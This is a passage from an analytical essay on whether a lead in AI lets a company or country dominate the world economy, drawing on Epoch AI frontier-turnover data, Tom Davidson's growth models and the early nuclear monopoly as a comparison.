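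Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to learn how to make it. A customer who has a program on its own computers can examine it closely, but one who uses it over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. Google has sold advertising beside its search results for decades without publishing exactly how it ranks pages. So a supplier can earn money from a system without revealing its design.

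A rival can sometimes train an imitation of a system using only its inputs and outputs, a method known as distillation. For example, it could send 100,000 invoices to the best invoice-reading system, record the answers and train its own model to give the same ones. This works well for narrow systems because a manageable number of examples can cover most of a small task. The supplier can limit each customer's use or forbid such training in its contracts, but it can't easily tell whether a customer processing invoices is also collecting examples.

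Engineers who change jobs may not be allowed to take code, but they remember which approaches failed, and that can save a new employer months of work. Leaks and theft can transfer the code itself, the training data, or a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

| Way of copying | If the owner sells the system | If the owner keeps it in-house |
|---|---|---|
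| Buying the product | Open to any customer the owner accepts | Closed |
| Reverse engineering | Easy if customers hold the program, harder over the internet | Only from traces in the finished goods |
| Training on outputs | Open to customers, within limits on use | Requires access to internal records |
| Hiring staff | The owner's engineers, and customers' staff who know how to use it | The owner's engineers and users |
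| Leaks and theft | More copies and more people with access | Fewer copies and fewer people, but still possible |
| Independent invention | Open | Open |

Keeping a system in-house therefore closes one channel completely and narrows most of the others. How much it hides depends on the task. If a program designs a cheaper bracket, a competitor can measure one that the manufacturer has sold without seeing the program. A program that controls a furnace reveals less, because a customer can't read the sequence of temperatures from the finished steel.

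Secrecy does not stop rivals from inventing the same thing independently. They can build their own invoice reader on a general-purpose model that anyone can rent, and they have reason to try once they know somebody else has succeeded. Independent invention is probably the most important way to catch up with a narrow system.

Secrecy also costs money. Suppose a system saves a manufacturer $100,000 a year and would save each of 99 similar firms the same amount. If the manufacturer charged each of them $50,000 a year, it would earn almost $5 million a year, minus the cost of serving them. If it refuses to sell, it gives up that income to keep a small cost advantage. A rival with a similar system could sell it, spend the income on research and overtake the manufacturer. Secrecy makes more sense for an owner that is already large in its trade, or for a government that can pay for it out of taxes.

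### Turnover at the frontier

AI developers have had strong reasons to protect their leads, so their record is useful evidence of how long one can last. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

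Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch's data.

These figures exaggerate how quickly companies lose the lead, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and o1 replaced it in December, so OpenAI led for more than six months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it. Some changes of leader may also be measurement error, because the margins were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two points more than o1, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

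The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, asks why OpenAI's lead in the summer of 2023 did not last. OpenAI had the most capable model and by far the most users, and its programmers could have used what they learned from those users to pull further ahead. "It simply did not happen", he writes. This is evidence that an early lead in AI does not automatically widen, at least at the speed of progress since 2023.

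Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how soon a capability becomes available to almost everyone. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best open models lagged behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

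The lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the older model's. The average difference in scores was 8 points. The leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers do not always release their best models.

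A general index may also be a poor guide to a particular task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of how well AI reasons about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. That lag is longer than the average on the index but still far too short for a manufacturer to become dominant through its lead on this task.

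Followers also pay less than the leader did. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though by different amounts for different tasks. A firm that spent $1 million a year running its systems in early 2023 would have been competing two years later with firms that could run equally good ones for less than $100,000 a year. Epoch also found that models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the best models' earlier performance within about a year. The price figures are more than a year old, and they cover the cost of running a model but not the cost of fitting it into a business.

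### What rivals can't download

National leads have lasted longer than company leads, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can take first place from one another without the United States losing it. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

Computing power is one likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling.

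A rival can copy a program in minutes, but it has to buy chips, house them and supply them with electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so money alone may not get a newcomer enough chips. Few firms can afford the capital spending, and those that can have to keep spending as their chips become outdated.

OpenAI and Anthropic, however, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half, Epoch AI estimates. If a developer's share of research matches its share of computing power, OpenAI was well short of the 30% that Kokotajlo thought would probably be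 enough. But this comparison is rough, because developers use much of their computing power to serve customers, and a company's share of the important research can exceed its share of computing power.

Epoch expects the top developers' share of the world's AI chips to grow within a few years. If they come to use most of the supply, they can expand only about as fast as chip factories do, which could slow their progress. Anyone trying to catch up would also have fewer chips available.

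So far, a large advantage in hardware has produced only a modest lead in capability. The five American companies own more than ten times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, but Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese developers can rent some of the computing power they lack, and published research also helps them. The hardware advantage may matter more for running models than for developing them, because a country with a model as good as the leader's still needs enough chips to run it for millions of workers. But the advantage would hardly protect an owner of software that reads invoices, which needs few chips.

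### When machines do the research

Kokotajlo has since added that leads could last longer than they do today if AI systems replace companies' researchers. Thousands of people now move between companies and talk to one another, but an automated company would have hardly anyone left who could leak its secrets. A foreign government couldn't place a human spy among programs, and a rival couldn't hire them away. A company with better AI might also become much harder to hack.

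He also thinks that people will copy products too slowly to keep up. Suppose a rival's engineers need a year to take apart a new machine and build their own version. If the leader progresses at 100 times the ordinary pace, it makes a century of ordinary progress in that year, so the copy is obsolete before it is finished.

But this assumes that the rival has no comparable AI. If the rival's AI makes copying 50 times faster, the copy takes about a week, and the leader makes only two years of ordinary progress in that time. There is no obvious reason AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator can learn from the finished product. With today's lags, a rival's AI would be a few months behind the leader's. At the present pace of progress, that would be good enough for most copying. But if AI became far better at research in those months, the rival could remain too slow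 to catch up.

Automation also makes a single theft more valuable. A researcher who changes employers takes part of what one person knows, while someone who steals the weights of an AI researcher gets the whole workforce and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A company with automated researchers would still have owners, security staff and technicians, any of whom might be careless or disloyal. Leaks might be less frequent than with human researchers, but each could do far more damage to the company's lead. Rivals could also still buy and study its products.

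The argument is about AI that can do research, which narrow systems can't. A firm with three hundred narrow systems still depends on people who know which tools were worth installing and how the work had to change. A competitor can hire those people, but it then has to reorganise its own departments, which may take years even if it can buy all the software at once.

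## From a lead to most of the world's output

A ten-year lead can make its owner rich, but the owner becomes economically dominant only if its output keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Ordinary growth doesn't guarantee this. The researcher Tom Davidson, in a Forethought article he calls speculative and tentative about whether one country could outgrow the world, notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. This growth is exponential, meaning that output grows at a constant percentage rate. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large a century later.

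A leader that grows slightly faster than other economies gains share slowly. In Haskel and Corrado's central forecasts, AI adds about 0.7 percentage points a year more to growth in the United States than in Europe. If the United States kept that advantage over the rest of the world, its share of world output would take almost 160 years to rise from a quarter to a half. Davidson's argument depends on a stronger assumption, that larger economies grow faster because they are larger.

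### Growth that speeds up

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here *Y₀* is an economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years that have passed and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If *k* is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, they develop as follows:

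| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 to 1 |

The follower reaches the leader's starting size in year 50 and stays 50 years behind, but those 50 years contain more and more growth. In Davidson's less extreme example, the leader's output is 50% larger and both economies grow at 3%, so the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years and the lead is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much. As in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, the lag stays the same only if the follower can't use the leader's ideas.

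Davidson expects growth to accelerate because he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will automate work, including physical labour. A rich country today can build more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers to run them. If machines could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour.

This loop alone would not make growth accelerate. If a fleet of robots builds a copy of itself every year, the number of robots doubles every year, which is fast but still exponential. Growth accelerates only if the larger economy also improves its technology faster, so that each generation of robots needs less time to build the next. Davidson therefore combines the new loop with older ones, such as the one in which richer economies can afford more research.

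The size of the effect depends heavily on how much faster a larger economy grows. In Davidson's equation, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If it raised the rate by only 15%, and the leader again started at 2% a year, the ratio after 40 years would be 2.3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

The equation must also fail before year 50, when it would make the leader's output infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord has studied this kind of growth in AI research, where better AI helps build better AI. According to the abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, he finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. It requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. For a physical economy, that would mean factories that build other factories in months, then days, then minutes. Ord also describes growth that is faster than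 exponential but never becomes infinite, so Davidson's argument doesn't depend on output becoming infinite.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Each economy in the table is self-sufficient, but real countries trade. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and the other countries trade with one another as a single bloc, the bloc is three times as large and grows three times as fast. In the table's units, the United States would grow from 1 to 1.25 in twenty years and the bloc from 3 to 7.5, so the American share would fall from 25% to 14%. This is why Davidson sets the threshold at half of world output.

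He doubts that the United States could use trade negotiations to get more than half of world output. A country whose share would shrink if talks failed has a weak position, and the other countries could propose dividing the gains so that all shares stayed the same. A country that already had 60% would have a much stronger position, because it could threaten to stop trading and still pull ahead.

Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for how a country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the American share by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States about 73% of world output, which Davidson rounds to about 70%. The same method raises China's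 share from a fifth to two-thirds.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. Britain took four centuries to make this gain, growing only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. Much of the gain also came before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain already produced about 3% of world output in 1700. After that, its output rose about 2.8-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same increase would take the United States to 48% of world output. Britain never came close to half, and other countries learned to build its machines.

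A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output and skip this stage. Davidson gives the United States about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. These shares total 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. It also has a majority only at market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences, the United States produces less than a fifth of world output and the European Union about 14%, so the bloc falls well short of half. Neither measure is quite right, because growth in Davidson's argument depends on the capacity to build more machines, and China has a larger share of manufacturing than of total output.

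### Suppliers, copying and later splits

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to work out for itself how to make the machines that ASML sells to chip factories. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States produced more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still do so afterwards, and it might use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson considers more likely. This would slow its growth but not reduce its output.

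Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss because very fast growth would soon make up for it. An economy that had shrunk to a third of its size would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year. At 3% growth, recovery would take 37 years, and few governments would accept that for a chance of dominance. His reply therefore holds only after growth has accelerated. It also assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If the United States had 60% of world output and fell to a third of its level while everyone else fell by half, the two sides would end up equal.

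The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology, and a country that leads in AI would likewise have to invent what others could imitate. He thinks it could keep its lead only through a large, coordinated government effort.

The leader's companies would resist such an effort because foreign sales are profitable. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both firms gain. But other firms in Germany can study the machine without paying the American firm for what they learn. The sale makes the United States richer while reducing its future share of world output.

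AI could even spread production more widely. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson describes German workers following instructions from American AI systems to make robots with the machines they already have. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If a German factory pays an American company for this advice, the payment counts as American output, but the rest of the value added in the factory is German. The American company's share of the gain would again depend on how many competitors it has.

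Davidson suggests two situations in which a country might make the effort anyway. A small group could seize power in a coup and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies could shut authoritarian countries out of their technology, as they have begun to do with export controls on AI chips. He thinks the second is more likely to result in economic dominance, and that China might lead a similar bloc if it got ahead in AI.

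A bloc that became dominant by excluding others would also set a precedent for excluding its own members. If 100 people each control an equal share of output, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. After seven such rounds, only two people are left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51.

Davidson thinks they might join anyway, either because they accept the risk or because AI gives them a way to make binding promises. He finds two other replies stronger. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold the first group together without giving any later faction a similar cause. And if the group is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to a bloc of independent countries, which is the only kind of actor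 that might have half of world output today.

Overall, Davidson thinks the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would work. He deliberately leaves out military responses.

### The single-company case

A company starts with a far smaller share of world output than a country does, but it can coordinate its decisions better. It can refuse a profitable sale that would help its rivals, whereas a government has to stop thousands of separate firms from making such sales. In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one AI company could produce more than everyone else combined.

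The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else, then using that lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also use lobbying or sabotage to hold back rivals. Once AI did far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

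A company with a lead in AI would still need factories, machines and other physical capital to carry out its plans. Davidson estimates that everyone else owns about $400 trillion of such capital, four times the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it could buy only a small part of this. It would have to build capital that could reproduce itself, and do so before another company caught up in AI.

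Davidson generously supposes that the company already has $1 trillion of such capital and that its monopoly will last another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, the company reaches $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine, which is more than everyone else's $400 trillion. Using the IMF's higher figure for world output in 2026, everyone else would have about $505 trillion, and if that grew by 3% a year, the company would finish slightly behind. One more doubling would put it far ahead, so the result depends much more on how fast its capital doubles than on exactly how much everyone else has.

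Davidson originally thought such a speed was unlikely. He estimated that soon after AGI arrives, physical capital would double in about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

He later added a note saying that he should have considered the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their own software very quickly without needing more chips. Such AI would be much more capable than the first AGI and might design capital that doubles much faster. He thought this made the company's success more plausible, but the article still describes it as unlikely.

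The imaginary manufacturer from earlier sections lacks both things this company needs. Its rivals can rent AI as good as its own, and its route planners and furnace controls can't build another factory, so it has to buy new capital with its profits at the same prices as everyone else.

### Unclaimed resources

An actor can also increase its share by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest example is sunlight, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If someone could collect the rest, and raw materials didn't run out first, output might rise as much as a billionfold.

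Whether this makes anyone dominant depends on how countries divide the new resources. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, which would leave its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would need a first-mover advantage, such as being able to keep later arrivals out.

Space could matter even without such an advantage, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others can catch up and its share will fall. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it can keep its 90% share after everyone has the same technology.

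Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, examined the first-mover advantage in space. They distinguish "soft" exclusion, in which the first mover occupies scarce places such as the best orbits and lunar sites, from "hard" exclusion, in which it shoots down rivals' rockets at launch. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space leaves the first mover with a large lead that others could still recover from, and about a 5% chance that it gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage.

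In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an article about competition for resources in space, Davidson guessed that Earth alone has enough room for growth to give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, though he added that he might be wrong.

### If the systems are only narrow

Davidson's argument is about machines that can replace people at every kind of work. Narrow systems could in principle produce the same loop if together they could do every task involved in mining metals, making chips, assembling robots, repairing them and supplying their electricity. The collection could then reproduce itself even though each system could do only its own task.

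But the loop can't sustain exponential growth if even a few of these tasks still need people. Imagine that building a robot takes 100 hours, of which machines can do 95 and people must do five. A million workers who each work 2,000 hours a year supply 2 billion hours, enough for 400 million robots a year. More robots don't raise this limit, because they can't do the five hours that need people. The total reaches 400 million robots after one year, 800 million after two, 1.6 billion after four and 3.2 billion after eight, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

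Growth speeds up again if people's part of the work keeps shrinking. If engineers halve the five hours every year, the same workers can build twice as many robots each year as the year before. But with narrow systems, someone has to build and connect a new system for each remaining task. Each redesign of the robot may also create tasks that no existing system can do.

A complete collection would therefore have to include systems that build other systems. Drexler's comprehensive services would include them, but three hundred tools for invoices, deliveries and furnaces wouldn't. Those tools would make the manufacturer richer, and it could buy more tools with the money, but it would have fewer and fewer tasks left where they could save much.

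If some tasks always need people, output also has a ceiling. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the ceiling is about 3.6 times the old level of output if people keep 5% of the tasks. If the United States reached this ceiling before anyone else had gained anything, it would produce about 55% of world output, enough for economic dominance at least for a while.

The followers could then catch up completely, because the leader's output would barely grow near the ceiling. Once every country had made the same 3.6-fold gain, the American share would be back at 25%. In Davidson's equation, a constant lag in time produces an ever larger gap in output, but with a fixed ceiling the gap eventually closes. The leader would keep its majority only if it had used its years ahead to acquire something that others couldn't copy, such as mineral deposits or the best places in space.

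### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could cause a second one. It covers only "narrow" AI, but uses the term for any AI that can't do everything people can, including ChatGPT and AI agents. Its figures therefore cover much more than the single-task systems in the many-systems argument.

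The Council of Economic Advisers collected forecasts of how much AI will raise output. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a gain of 1.5% in the United States after ten years, and Goldman Sachs projects 7% worldwide over the same period. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues forecast a gain of 20% to 45% after ten years, the highest of the forecasts that assume AI only partly replaces human labour. If the United States gained 45% and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%.

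Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do all human tasks, the world economy might grow by 45% a year. A country that grew at that rate while the others did not grow would go from a quarter of world output to half in about three years. Whether a rich country becomes dominant therefore depends mostly on whether AI replaces all human labour or only some of it.

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, spending on AI raised American output by an annualised 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This doesn't rule out the lowest forecasts, which are about what AI will do for productivity. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, even if its computers later turn out to be of little use.

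Many economists would reject an earlier step in Davidson's argument. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the leader's growth stays close to exponential, and a higher growth rate would take generations to give it most of the world's output. Their view deserves considerable weight for narrow systems, because bottleneck tasks remain by definition. It is weaker for machines that can do all work, because past growth data come from economies that needed people.

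National figures show a much larger gap in AI investment than in AI use. American companies received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, although the Council of Economic Advisers also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. Yet the United States accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.

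These figures point to a divergence between groups of countries. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) likewise describes the report's subject as a divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. The first Great Divergence also benefited a group of countries, which competed with one another. The European Union's share of world output, adjusted for price differences, fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, so an economy can belong to the rich group and still lose share.

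A single country would have a better chance of outgrowing the others if labour came mainly from chips. In another Forethought paper, Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and he expects automation to turn that advantage into faster research and many more AI workers. China now has more than four times as many human workers as the United States. Full automation could give the United States the larger workforce, counting AI workers, but with narrow systems both countries would still depend on their people for the work machines can't do.

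## How the case differs from nuclear weapons

An economy would need years to outgrow all the others, and most of its gains would come from making and selling things. When governments call a technology strategic, they are usually thinking of a faster and more violent kind of power, and their standard example is the atomic bomb.

Here, a *concentrated* technology is one with five features that an outsider can check: a single device has a decisive effect, a clear threshold separates having the technology from lacking it, the key materials are scarce, rivals can see it being produced, and the owner can coerce people who are not customers. Nuclear weapons have all five to a large degree, but the imaginary manufacturer's route planners and invoice readers have almost none.

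| Feature | Nuclear weapons | A large set of narrow AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one device | Destroys a city | Lowers the cost of one task |
| Threshold of possession | A working design and enough material for a chain reaction | None, since each system adds a little |
| Key materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Records, engineers and a model that many firms can rent |
| Visibility of production | Large plants, and tests that leave traces | Ordinary offices, with only the results on view |
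| Effect on others | Force, or the threat of it | Lower prices and lost customers |

### Comparing the features

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 killed at least 70,000 people. A typical narrow system saves a firm a fraction of 1% of its costs. A competitor without that system loses very little, so the owner gains almost no power over anyone by refusing to sell it.

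Nuclear weapons have a physical threshold because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass to keep going. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the same design with 3 kg would have produced far less than half the explosion. By contrast, half of the manufacturer's three hundred AI systems would give it roughly half the savings. In practice, even the line between having nuclear weapons and not having them is a little blurred. Israel has never confirmed that it has them, and Japan has enough plutonium and skill to build them fairly quickly.

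Narrow systems might have something like a threshold when nearly all tasks are automated. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, making the last nine of ninety-nine tasks free multiplied output by 100. A country that automated those nine before its rivals did would be far richer than them, even though it had automated only a few more tasks. But few systems make a task free, and rivals would have plenty of time to notice a country that had already automated ninety.

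Rivals also know when to act if there is a clear threshold. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A manufacturer installing its two-hundredth AI system would not shock anyone in the same way. The lack of a threshold could therefore help an actor that relies on many systems, because its rivals may respond late or never agree that there is anything to respond to.

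The scarcity of weapons-grade material has kept the number of nuclear powers to nine in more than eighty years. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it or making plutonium takes large plants and years of work. By contrast, a firm that wants a narrow AI system to read invoices needs some old invoices, an engineer and access to a general-purpose model.

Nuclear production is also easier to detect. In September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific five days after the first Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test three weeks later. A new forecasting program cannot be detected this way. Rivals can see its owner's prices fall and sales rise, but they may not know which of the owner's tools are responsible.

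The last difference is probably the most important for power. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten people who have never traded with it. The manufacturer gains only when somebody chooses to buy from it, and its customers can leave, tax it or change the law. An economy can also coerce others by withholding something they need, but only if they can't get it elsewhere.

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), written by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology on destructive power, cost, complexity, civilian uses and difficulty of monitoring. Nuclear weapons are expensive and complex, and governments can monitor them fairly well. Allen and Chan expected AI to have many more civilian uses and to be harder to monitor, and thought some of its dangerous applications might be cheap and simple.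 This made AI look more like cyber and biological technology, and in some ways harder to govern than any of the four.

A technology can be dangerous without making its owner dominant. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its irreversible, worldwide risks, but with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on productivity and work. If anyone can use cheap AI to do great harm, the world may become less secure without any one actor dominating it.

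### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It also had the largest economy. According to Angus Maddison's estimates, which adjust for price differences, it produced about 27% of world output in 1950 and the Soviet Union about 10%. If a decisive weapon and a leading economy were together enough for domination, the United States should have dominated the world in those four years.

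Instead, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across most of eastern Europe. It rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, and it blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In China, the communists were about to win the civil war against a government the United States had supported.

In the first years after the Second World War, the American nuclear arsenal was much smaller than its reputation suggested. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) gives a stockpile of two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The stockpile reached about 170 in 1949. None of the bombs in these years was ready to use, because assembling one took 39 people more than two days.

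Delivery was also uncertain. Through 1948 the United States had only about 30 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all based in New Mexico. They would have needed airfields overseas, and crews would have had to fly most of the way without fighter escort and find their targets with poor maps. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade could not carry atomic bombs.

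In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for a full attack, with 133 atomic bombs dropped on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, and it thought Soviet forces could still advance into western Europe.

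Even a successful nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would have raised the American share of world output only slightly. If it had cut Soviet production by 35% and left American output unchanged, that share would have risen from about 27% to just over 28%. Nuclear weapons can make a rival poorer, but to be economically dominant, their owner would still have to produce more than half of the world's remaining output.

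The Soviet army gave Moscow a threat of its own. American planners estimated that it had 175 divisions, while the United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that only about a third of those divisions were at full strength. But American leaders at the time believed the larger figure and expected to lose most of western Europe in the first months of a war.

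The Americans were also unwilling to use the bomb to dominate others. During the Berlin crisis, Truman told his advisers that it was not an ordinary military weapon, since it killed women and children, and he refused to hand it over to the armed forces. Others were less reluctant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though the United States did neither.

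The shortage of bombs and bombers explains the first three years fairly well, but not what followed. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred, yet the Americans accepted a stalemate in Korea. Moral reluctance, worried allies and fear for western Europe must have mattered more by then.

The American government also didn't know how much time it had. Three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency was still reporting that the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953. A leader who expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to take a terrible risk now.

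This history suggests that a nuclear monopoly isn't enough for dominance. The owner also needs many weapons, a reliable way to deliver them and the will to use them before the monopoly ends. The will may be the hardest to predict. Hitler's government would hardly have had Truman's scruples, so one case involving a democracy that had just fought a world war can't show that every monopoly would end the same way.

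The same history is evidence against the many-systems route. In the late 1940s the United States had the largest economy and nuclear weapons that no other country could match, but it still couldn't impose its will on the Soviet Union. A country with only the economic lead would have less to threaten others with. The United States also used much of its advantage to strengthen other countries, including about $13 billion in aid to western Europe under the Marshall Plan. A country that wanted more than half of world output would have to do nearly the opposite.

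### Enabling technologies

Most European countries had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the 19th century. According to Horowitz, the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and then defeated France in 1870–71. This is one of the best precedents for the many-systems argument, because Prussia won with several technologies that its enemies also had.

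The precedent also has a limit. Prussia's advantage was in organisation, which took its rivals longer to copy than a rifle, but their armies still reorganised too soon for Prussia to dominate the world. The German Empire that came out of these wars became the strongest power in continental Europe but did not rule the continent.

Horowitz treats narrow AI as an enabling technology, like electricity, and his argument centres on organisation. A country's gains from such a technology depend on how the country uses it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly as spotters for its world-leading battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the British.

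Horowitz's adoption capacity theory of how military innovations spread is based on what an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Technologies with commercial uses generally spread faster. Merchants as well as armies used railways, so dense networks appeared around the world and no country kept a lasting lead. Similarly, software that recognises objects in holiday photographs can do much the same for drone video. If military AI stays this close to civilian AI, Horowitz expects followers to catch up quickly and the gap between great powers to narrow.

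He also describes a world in which leads last longer. That could happen if the most important military systems came from secret defence research, or if training them cost so much that only the richest companies and countries could afford it. The training costs of today's leading models fit this second possibility quite well, but the cost of a typical narrow system does not.

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also likens AI more to electricity or the combustion engine than to a nuclear device. Horowitz and Allen wrote it with two colleagues, so it is more a restatement than independent support.

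### How great powers rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on the comparison with electricity. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use and which improve through many further inventions. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that adopting these technologies widely can shift the balance of power because they have potential users in nearly every sector.

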